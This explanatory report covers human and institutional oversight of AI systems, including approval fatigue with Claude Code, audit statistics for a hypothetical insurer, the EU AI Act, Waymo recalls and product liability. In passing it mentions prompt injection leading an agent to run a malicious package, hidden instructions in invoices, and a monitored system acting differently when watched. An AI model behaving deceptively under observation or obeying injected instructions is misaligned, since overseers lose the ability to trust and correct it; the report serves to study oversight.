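Review is harder to sustain when users must approve every step an AI system takes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it prompts the user for approval before it acts.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they examine plans more closely, although they may reject a plan over taste rather than safety.

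A controlled experiment gives better evidence of approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

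Anthropic compared the testers with its "auto mode", in which a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those it judges risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of those, and they stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. Using both would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so the human check added almost nothing to the automatic one in this experiment.

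The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer with a real database. Testers who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain part of the decline. Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had made auto mode the default. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't make people behave safely, but wants more independent confirmation of the safety results. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which ordinary-looking instructions tell the agent to run a malicious package. A tired user would probably approve that command too.

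Interruptions also lead people to switch the control off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of this gap.

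Experienced Claude Code users give the agent more autonomy but also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by a user's 750th session. As users gained similar experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring and argues that oversight does not require approving every action.

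That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many harmful actions users caught. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching also prevents harm only if the person can step in in time. Only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic examined on its service for outside developers appeared irreversible, according to Claude's own classification. If a system asked for approval only for those, a person would see one prompt instead of 125 and might be more likely to read it. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

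The claims assistant could follow the same pattern. It could open a policy or read an invoice without permission, but a person would have to approve the refusal letter.

### When output grows faster than review

Even a well-designed review can fail if the AI system produces more work than people can check. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output per developer, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted), roughly doubled within ten months.

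The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

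The number of pull requests with no human review grew more than their percentage did, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 later, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase.

The company's quality measures did not get worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature shortly after an AI-written change. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people no longer did, the human reviews had never caught much, or the measures were too crude to show any damage. He and colleagues see the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss undiscovered defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They studied a single company with unusually favourable conditions for using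 AI.

They recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any output target, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. The insurer would make the equivalent mistake if it doubled the number of claims the assistant handles but kept the same 11 reviewers. Each refusal would then get five minutes of review, although nobody had decided that five minutes was enough.

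### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Some laws require human review. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems, which providers must design so that people can effectively oversee them. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
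- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt

Under the EU AI Act, deployers of remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under national or EU law.

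The article covers information and authority at length, but not how much time a reviewer gets or whether they have any reason to disagree. Another article requires deployers to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, which might be read to include time. The claims assistant may fall outside these rules, because the Act's list of high-risk insurance uses covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not claims for fire or water damage.

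Results from the trained physicians in Pakistan suggest that awareness of automation bias is a weak protection. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the provider can display a warning on the screen, but it does not control the insurer's requirement that a reviewer finish 90 files an hour.

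It is also unclear how an inspector would check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. One answer would be to measure the catch rate, but someone would still have to decide what rate is acceptable. The rules for the Act's listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards meant to help companies comply.

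### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them. This gives officials a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility by pointing to the person who signed off.

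The insurer could use its reviewers in this way. If customers complained about the assistant, the insurer could truthfully answer that a person looks at every refusal, without mentioning that the person has 40 seconds for each one.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed human review works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

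One reply is that people sometimes catch errors. Green himself discusses Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect overrode mistaken scores from a risk tool. They also had the details of the report, so they did not depend on the score alone. Another reply is that many of the failures come from poor design. Fifty prompts in a row, or a recommendation shown before the reviewer has thought about the case, would weaken anybody's judgement, and an organisation can change both. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency could still use human review if it had evidence that the review worked.

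Human review can do more than lower the error rate. A customer may have an explanation that the forms have no place for, and only someone with the authority to depart from the assistant's decision can act on it. Without a legal requirement, a company might remove that person to save money and never carry out the institutional checks. These are reasons to give customers a real hearing when they dispute a decision, but they do little to justify a hurried look at every file.

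### Doubts among financial regulators

Financial regulators have begun to express similar doubts. In February 2026, industry participants told the Bank of England that AI was straining traditional controls, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*. A "human in the loop" is a person who checks or approves the system's outputs.

By May, executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, thought that checking individual outputs was inadequate, according to Alexander (2026) in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They thought it was more important for firms to keep overall responsibility for the process.

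According to the law firm Freshfields, the FSB's sound practices for financial institutions match oversight to the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. They describe six forms of human oversight, including direct approval of every decision and arrangements in which people handle only the exceptions.

At the insurer, one executive could be accountable for the whole claims process, including the number of wrong refusals that reviewers miss each month. Unlike the reviewers, the executive could give them more time or switch the assistant off. But the executive would know the number only if specialists kept re-deciding a sample of claims. A customer with a burnt-out kitchen would also still need someone to read their claim properly.

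## Monitoring after release

Companies have long monitored ordinary software for crashes, delays and failed requests. If the insurer's intake program stops, an automatic alert can wake an engineer within minutes. The claims assistant could pass all these checks while its decisions got worse. It would stay online, answer in four seconds and produce a well-formatted refusal letter, whether or not the refusal was correct. (All the insurer's figures are illustrative.)

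Ordinary software can also fail without crashing, as the intake program did when it rejected claims filed on day 30. But once an engineer corrects that rule, the program applies it correctly until somebody changes the code or the policy. The assistant's error rate, however, can rise even if nobody at the insurer changes anything.

By 2008, software developers were adopting methods that automate quality checks throughout a program's life, and they later extended these methods to machine learning. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues consider such tools only a small part of what advanced AI systems need.

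### Changes in claims, correct answers and the model

Drift can start with the inputs, as when garages begin to write their invoices with AI tools. The insurer can detect this without knowing whether any decision was right, by comparing this month's documents with those it used in testing. It could compare their length, their language and the share that contain handwriting. A change in the inputs may be harmless, as when a hailstorm brings thousands of unusual claims and the assistant decides them well.

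The correct answer can also change while the inputs stay the same. Statisticians call this concept drift. Suppose a court rules that an exclusion for gradual leaks does not apply to a pipe that leaked for only a week. The assistant would keep refusing such claims, but the refusals would now be wrong. No automatic comparison of papers or decisions would reveal this, so the insurer needs someone to follow court rulings and policy changes and report them to the people who run the assistant.

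The provider may update the model or change its settings. The insurer can check for this by running the same 1,000 old claims every night and counting the decisions that differ from a stored set. Some will differ by chance. If two runs of one version normally disagree on 2% of claims, the insurer should expect about 20 differences, and 40 would be a strong sign that something had changed. This check needs no specialists, but it can't show whether the new decisions are better or worse.

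### From log to action

To measure errors directly, the insurer needs a record of every claim. Each record should contain the papers as the assistant received them, the policy text it looked up, the model version and settings, the decision, and what the reviewer did. If the record held only the original invoice, nobody could tell that the scanning program had cut off the total. These records include private details such as medical histories, so the insurer has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

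Staff then draw a random sample of decisions. If they examined only complaints, they would learn nothing about customers who never complain.

Specialists decide the sampled claims again without seeing the earlier decisions. They make mistakes too. If they wrongly mark 1% of correct decisions as errors, a true error rate of 1% will look like 2%. A second specialist can check the apparent errors, which would be only about ten in a sample of 500.

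The insurer compares the result with a baseline and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit it set in advance. The alarm should go to someone with the authority to switch the assistant off. In one of the workshops behind the NIST report, a participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". After a first alarm, the insurer might double the size of the audit. If the larger audit confirms the rise, the insurer might send the affected claims to staff or bring back the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Staff would then use the log to find the claims the assistant had wrongly refused and decide them again.

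### How long a rise in errors can go unnoticed

Suppose the assistant's rate of wrong refusals rises from 1% of all claims to 1.5%. The insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting this, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With p₀ as the old rate and p₁ as the new one, the number of claims it has to audit is about

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The result is about 2,800 claims. Specialists would expect to find 28 errors among them at the old rate and 42 at the new one, and the alarm would sound if they found more than about 37.

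At 500 audited claims a month, this takes nearly six months. By then the assistant would have wrongly refused about 2,800 more customers than at the old rate. If reviewers caught 60% of these errors, more than 1,100 would still have reached customers.

If the insurer tested each month's 500 claims separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 46%. A single month's sample is also too small to reveal the rise reliably, because the specialists would expect to find 7.5 errors instead of 5.

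Sequential tests add up the evidence as it arrives. One of the best known is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The insurer keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each error adds 1, each audited claim subtracts a small amount k, and the score never drops below zero. The best value of k for these two rates is

k = ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)] / ln[p₁(1 − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₁))]

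which is about 0.0123, or 6.2 for a month's 500 claims. At the old rate, errors add an average of 5 a month, so the score keeps falling back towards zero. At the new rate they add 7.5, and the score tends to climb until it reaches the alarm level.

The table gives approximate averages, assuming that the error rate jumps just as a test begins.

| Method | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a rise to 1.5% | Time to detect a rise to 3% |
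|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test of 2,800 claims, repeated | 9 years | 7 months | 6 months |
| CUSUM, alarm at 9.6 | 9 years | 6 months | 1 month |
| CUSUM, alarm at 7 | 3 years | 4 months | 3 weeks |

At the same false alarm rate, CUSUM detects the small rise only slightly sooner but the large one about five months sooner. Lowering the alarm level speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. An insurer can tolerate a few extra false alarms if it responds to a first alarm only by auditing more claims.

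Auditing only refusals can save even more time, because all the wrong refusals are among the 10,000 or so claims that the assistant refuses each month. Specialists would see the share of errors rise from 10% to about 14%, and around 340 audits would be enough to detect the change. At 500 audits a month, that would take three weeks. The insurer would need a separate, smaller audit to find wrong approvals.

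Random audits rarely find serious errors, the wrong refusals that cost a customer $50,000 or more. If there were 20 serious errors a month, the insurer's limit, a random monthly sample of 500 claims would contain one about every ten months. Specialists could instead decide every large refusal again, which would take about 33 hours a month if there are 200 of them.

An overall error rate can also hide a large rise in one group. Suppose the whole increase comes from the 5% of claims with handwritten invoices, where the error rate goes from 1% to 11%. If the insurer tracked these claims separately and raised an alarm at two or more errors in 30 audits, it would have an 86% chance of detecting the problem. However, an insurer that tracks 20 groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, should expect an average of one false alarm per round.

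### When the right answer comes late or never

Even a well-planned audit depends on someone being able to work out the right answer. Rao and colleagues cite a finding by Dolin and others that correct answers for deployed systems are often late, costly or unavailable.

Appeals are one source of correct answers, but they arrive late, and many customers never appeal. Suppose 400 wrong refusals reach customers each month and 10% of those customers appeal, which makes 40 appeals. If wrong refusals rise to 600 while the assistant's reasons become more convincing, only 6% might appeal. The insurer would then see 36 appeals and might think the assistant had improved. Wrong approvals are even harder to detect this way, since a customer who receives too much money has little reason to report it.

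The insurer can spot problems sooner by tracking the assistant's refusal rate, which it can measure without knowing which decisions were correct. The assistant normally refuses about 2,300 claims a week. A rise in wrong refusals from 1% to 1.5% would add about 115, which is two and a half times the usual random variation. However, a wave of fraud would also increase refusals, and a rise in wrong approvals could hide a rise in wrong refusals. A change in the refusal rate is therefore most useful as a reason to start a larger audit at once.

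Some claims may have no single right answer. For example, two specialists might disagree on whether a repair bill is reasonable. If they disagree with each other on 4% of claims, and the assistant disagrees with each of them on 4%, it agrees with them as often as another specialist would. The insurer can monitor whether the assistant's rate of disagreement with specialists rises above the rate between specialists.

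A second AI model could check all 100,000 decisions cheaply, but it might share the assistant's errors and drift as well. It makes more sense to keep the random sample and use the second model to choose extra claims for specialists to examine. Random sampling also helps to address deceptive behaviour, which Rao and colleagues list as a barrier to monitoring because a system might act differently when it detects that someone is watching. If the insurer chooses claims for audit only after the assistant has decided them, the assistant cannot detect which ones the specialists will see.

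### Monitoring how people rely on the assistant

Reviewers' habits can change even if the assistant stays the same. The easiest measure to collect is the override rate, the share of the assistant's decisions that reviewers overturn.

The override rate can fall because the assistant has improved or because reviewers are catching fewer of its errors. Suppose the assistant used to make 1,000 wrong refusals a month, of which reviewers overturned 600, and reviewers now overturn 300. If the assistant now makes 500 wrong refusals and reviewers still catch 60% of them, 200 errors escape. If it still makes 1,000 and reviewers catch only 30%, 700 escape. The override rate falls by about the same amount in both cases. It would also fall if reviewers stopped overturning correct refusals, or if the assistant's remaining errors were harder to spot.

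An audit of 500 refusals that reviewers upheld would help show whether the assistant has improved or the reviewers have become less careful. Specialists would find about 11 errors in the first case and about 36 in the second. Reviewers can also be tested with planted wrong refusals. If they used to agree with 40% of these and now agree with 70%, they are probably relying on the assistant too much, provided the planted errors were equally hard to spot both times.

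Review times are harder to interpret. A reviewer may work faster because of experience, or leave a file open during lunch. The log could also record whether the reviewer opened the original invoice before upholding a refusal, which is more direct evidence of checking. The insurer should also compare how reviewers handle different kinds of claim. If the assistant makes more mistakes on handwritten invoices, reviewers with calibrated trust should check those more closely. Checking all claims equally closely would suggest that their trust does not depend on how reliable the assistant is.

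Reviewers may change their behaviour once they know what the insurer measures. If managers set a minimum review time, some reviewers will simply wait before they click. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this problem as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people aim for it. Planted errors are harder to game because a reviewer has to find the errors to score well.

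Surveys are a weak substitute. According to one workshop participant, people are likely to ignore automatic pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Rao and colleagues also found that organisations make too little use of the usage data they already collect.

### What practitioners told NIST

For the NIST report, the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 participants from federal agencies, one had 26 outside specialists, and the largest had 157 people, including model developers, deployers and academics. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, along with passages from 87 papers. They arrived at six categories of monitoring:

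| Category | Question | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Wrong refusals found in audits |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Crashes, delays and backlogs |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Catch rates and unclear refusal letters |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Hidden instructions in invoices |
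| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Missed legal deadlines |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Refusals concentrated in poorer areas |

Many problems apply to every category. Participants said they lacked trusted standards and often did not know what to measure. They also described a shortage of qualified staff, high costs and competitive pressure to release products quickly. Some wanted help choosing a baseline and deciding how large a change should trigger action. Logs from a system spread over many machines can be hard to combine.

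Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. Security was more prominent in the papers than in the workshops. These proportions depend on whom NIST invited and which papers it selected, so they don't show how common each problem is. The report doesn't test any monitoring method and is mainly useful as a list of problems that practitioners recognise.

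It leaves open how often to monitor. The claims example suggests starting from how much harm the insurer will accept before an alarm. If the error rate rises by half a percentage point, the assistant wrongly refuses another 500 customers a month. An insurer that wants to detect the rise before it affects 1,000 customers has two months. That is too short for its random audit but long enough for an audit of refusals.

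### Incident databases

Monitoring by one company does not automatically help others. If the insurer discovers the handwriting fault, other insurers with the same model may never hear of it. Developers may not know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them.

Incident databases are meant to spread this knowledge. Rao and colleagues name three: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each uses its own criteria, and people disagree about what counts as an AI incident. One workshop participant said incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A thousand families who each lose $2,000 to a wrong refusal may attract no coverage, especially if none of them knows about the others.

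A database of this kind can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, because it doesn't record how many times similar systems worked correctly. A rise in reports could mean more failures, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. The insurer could still use the reports to develop test cases. If another company's system had rejected photographed receipts, the insurer could check its own assistant for the same fault.

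Crash data for self-driving cars are more complete. US rules require operators to report crashes, and the robotaxi company Waymo combines its reports with the distance its cars have driven to calculate a crash rate.

### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

When monitoring reveals a problem, developers usually release an update, which can introduce new faults. Regulators would delay useful repairs if they reviewed every update from scratch, but a safe product might become unsafe if they reviewed none.

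US law offers a compromise for medical devices. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve certain future changes when it authorises a device, based on a "predetermined change control plan" submitted by the manufacturer. In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, set out how they will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows its approved plan can make those changes without a new application. Other significant changes still need FDA review.

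The insurer could put a similar plan in its contract. The contract might let the provider retrain the assistant on new invoice layouts if the new version passes an agreed test, but require permission before the assistant decides a new type of claim. Such a plan covers only deliberate changes, so it doesn't protect a hospital whose patients change or an insurer whose customers start sending different documents.

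Problems with medical AI often appear soon after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error.

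These figures are a reason to monitor new devices especially closely, but they do not show that 6% of devices fail. Newer devices had less time to be recalled, and a recall may be for an ordinary software defect. A recall also requires someone to notice the problem, so a device whose answers slowly become less accurate might never be counted.

### Waymo and the California freeways

Waymo's experience in November 2026 shows that a recall does not always come with a repair. By the company's own analysis, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. That is 82% fewer than the 3.77 per million miles for human drivers in similar conditions.

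An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo vehicles crashed less often than human drivers, at 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the reductions by city as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's own analysis of injury crashes, however, found a larger reduction in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on what researchers count and compare.

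Waymo's cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes. After incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May, the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It paused freeway rides and gradually resumed them from late July (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Its cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

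On November 5, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the construction-zone incident had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026)). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

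Waymo's good crash record is compatible with the ban. The company reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so they would not have raised its injury rate. Its human benchmark also excludes freeways. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. A regulator that looked only at injuries would have missed the earlier warning from near misses and had to wait until a car hit somebody, perhaps a road worker.

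Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. One covered a software update, which Waymo had finished on November 6, to improve how its cars respond to police officers and others directing traffic by hand. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Until Waymo has a fix, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

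An update can also fail to solve the problem. Federal regulators are investigating whether an update Waymo released in late 2025 failed to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

Restricting use can reduce harm before anyone finds the cause. With freeway driving restricted, Waymo's cars still provide more than half a million rides a week on other streets. However, some passengers will have slower journeys, and others will travel with human drivers instead. Waymo's published comparison can't show whether the restriction makes freeway travel safer, because its benchmark excludes freeways.

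A restriction works only if the system can reliably detect where it applies. Waymo could not simply program its cars to avoid closed lanes, because the cars had failed to respond properly to those lanes. Freeways are marked on a map, so the company could exclude them all. If the insurer's software could reliably recognise handwriting, the insurer could send the 5,000 affected claims a month to staff, which would take about six full-time people at ten minutes a claim. If not, it might have to send all 30,000 motor claims, which would take about 33 people.

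Before the ban ends, Waymo has to show the California regulator that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The 11 known incidents happened over 40 days. If the cars drove as far as they did in those 40 days, in similar conditions and without another incident, Waymo could be about 95% confident that the incident rate had fallen below 27% (3/11) of its previous level, assuming incidents are independent. The evidence would be weaker in practice because several cars sometimes enter the same closure, so incidents are not always independent. Waymo can collect some of this evidence without risking another driverless incident, because it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

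## Who is accountable when an AI system causes harm

In June, the insurer's audit finds a claim from March. A family's kitchen had burned and their policy covered the repairs, but the assistant rejected the claim because the builder's invoice was handwritten. (The case and all the insurer's figures are illustrative.) The policy is a contract, so the insurer owes the family the money whatever caused the mistake.

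It is harder to say who is to blame. The provider's engineers never wrote a rule about handwriting. The insurer supplied the old files from which the model learned to count handwriting against a claim, but nobody there knew the files contained that pattern. A reviewer who had 40 seconds for the file upheld the refusal, and the manager who set that pace never saw the claim. When the intake program rejected claims filed on day 30, an investigator could at least name the programmer who typed the wrong comparison.

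Being accountable can mean having to compensate the victim, explain what happened or accept blame, and these duties can fall on different people. For example, an insurer may owe compensation even if it was not careless, and a reviewer may be blamed for a mistake they did not have time to prevent.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He started from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine has that control. The maker of a learning machine loses some of it, but the operator doesn't gain it, because neither can predict what the machine will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines,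 which seemed unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

The main objection is that people can be responsible for a harm without predicting the particular case. A haulage company that sends out lorries with worn brakes doesn't know which one will crash. Similarly, the insurer could not have predicted that this family would be refused, but its tests had shown that about 1% of decisions would be wrong refusals. People at the insurer chose to release the assistant, to give reviewers 40 seconds, and how easy to make appeals. An investigator can trace each choice to a meeting or a signature. Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people decide to assign responsibility, and that the technology does not make one inevitable.

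This objection is strongest for errors that testing has revealed and weaker for harms that nobody had reason to look for, such as the refusal of invoices written with AI tools. Even then, someone chose whether the insurer would have a way to notice surprises. But a dozen people may each have made a reasonable choice, and their small shares of blame may add up to less than seems proportionate to a family's loss. So there may still be a gap in blame, even though a court can find someone to pay.

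Organisations can also create an accountability gap by handing approvals to an AI system. Dykstra points out that a colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and punished, and has professional and legal duties. When an AI agent approves something, nobody is responsible unless the organisation has arranged for someone to be. For every claim the assistant approves, the insurer should therefore be able to name the person who allowed it to approve claims of that kind.

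### Moral crumple zones

When an automated system fails, people sometimes blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human closest to the system takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

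One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the plane. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors. But automation had left pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude, a problem Bainbridge had described in control rooms 26 years earlier.

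A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how unevenly blame can be divided. An Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but did not correctly predict her path. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a failure to guard against complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

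Vasquez was not doing the job, so at least some of the blame was deserved. But Elish argues that an operator's mistake can draw attention away from the decisions that made it likely. The investigators could trace those decisions, which supports the objection to Matthias, but those responsible for them did not face the same consequences as Vasquez.

The insurer can partly guard against this by comparing its reviewers. Suppose 11 reviewers together miss 400 wrong refusals a month. If each misses about 36, the cause is probably something they share, such as the time limit or the screen design, and disciplining the reviewer who handled the family's claim would not fix it. If one misses 150 and the others about 25 each, the insurer should have reason to examine that reviewer's work after checking that all 11 received similar claims.

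### No-fault liability in the EU

The law can require someone to pay without first deciding who was to blame. Under no-fault liability, a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, extends this rule to software. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older products.

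Software counts as a product under the new rules whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The rules do not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

"Defective" has a wider meaning in law than in engineering. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A fault in the model can therefore make a product defective even if no line of code is wrong.

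If the family's fire started because an AI system controlling their boiler let it overheat, the manufacturer could not escape liability by arguing that the system had learned this behaviour after the sale. Under the directive, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Matthias treated unpredictability as a reason the maker could not be liable, whereas under the directive the maker accepts that risk by selling the product.

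Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after the sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from software or an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A provider keeps this control for as long as it can update its model remotely.

Under the directive, courts also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which can include misuse caused by a lack of concentration. A warning alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe. The family's lawyer could argue that because automation bias is foreseeable, a manufacturer should not rely on the owner to watch a boiler display that is almost always right.

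### Proving that an AI system was defective

The family would still have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. With a trained model, this could be nearly impossible for someone outside the company, so the directive makes it easier in several ways.

If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the boiler's logs. The court can also require the manufacturer to present technical evidence in an easily understood form. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to, the court presumes that the boiler was defective. It also presumes this if the family shows that the boiler broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Where the law requires a logging function, the lack of one can be such a breach.

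The logs may not be enough to prove the claim. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the family needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the fire. They would not have to explain how the model works. The manufacturer can challenge any of these presumptions, for instance with evidence that an electrician damaged the wiring.

Manufacturers keep one defence that could matter a great deal for AI. They are not liable if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at any point while they controlled the product. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance.

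People often find model faults by testing, which would weaken a provider's defence that a fault was undiscoverable because nobody can read the parameters. An engineer who thought to compare typed and handwritten invoices could detect the insurer's fault without understanding its cause. The defence looks more plausible for a boiler that overheats only in a very rare combination of weather and settings. Courts will have to decide how much testing makes a defect discoverable, and EU countries may keep or introduce rules that remove the defence in some cases.

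### Losses that the directive does not cover

The family could use the directive against the boiler's manufacturer, but not against the provider of the assistant that refused their claim. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. Pure financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves.

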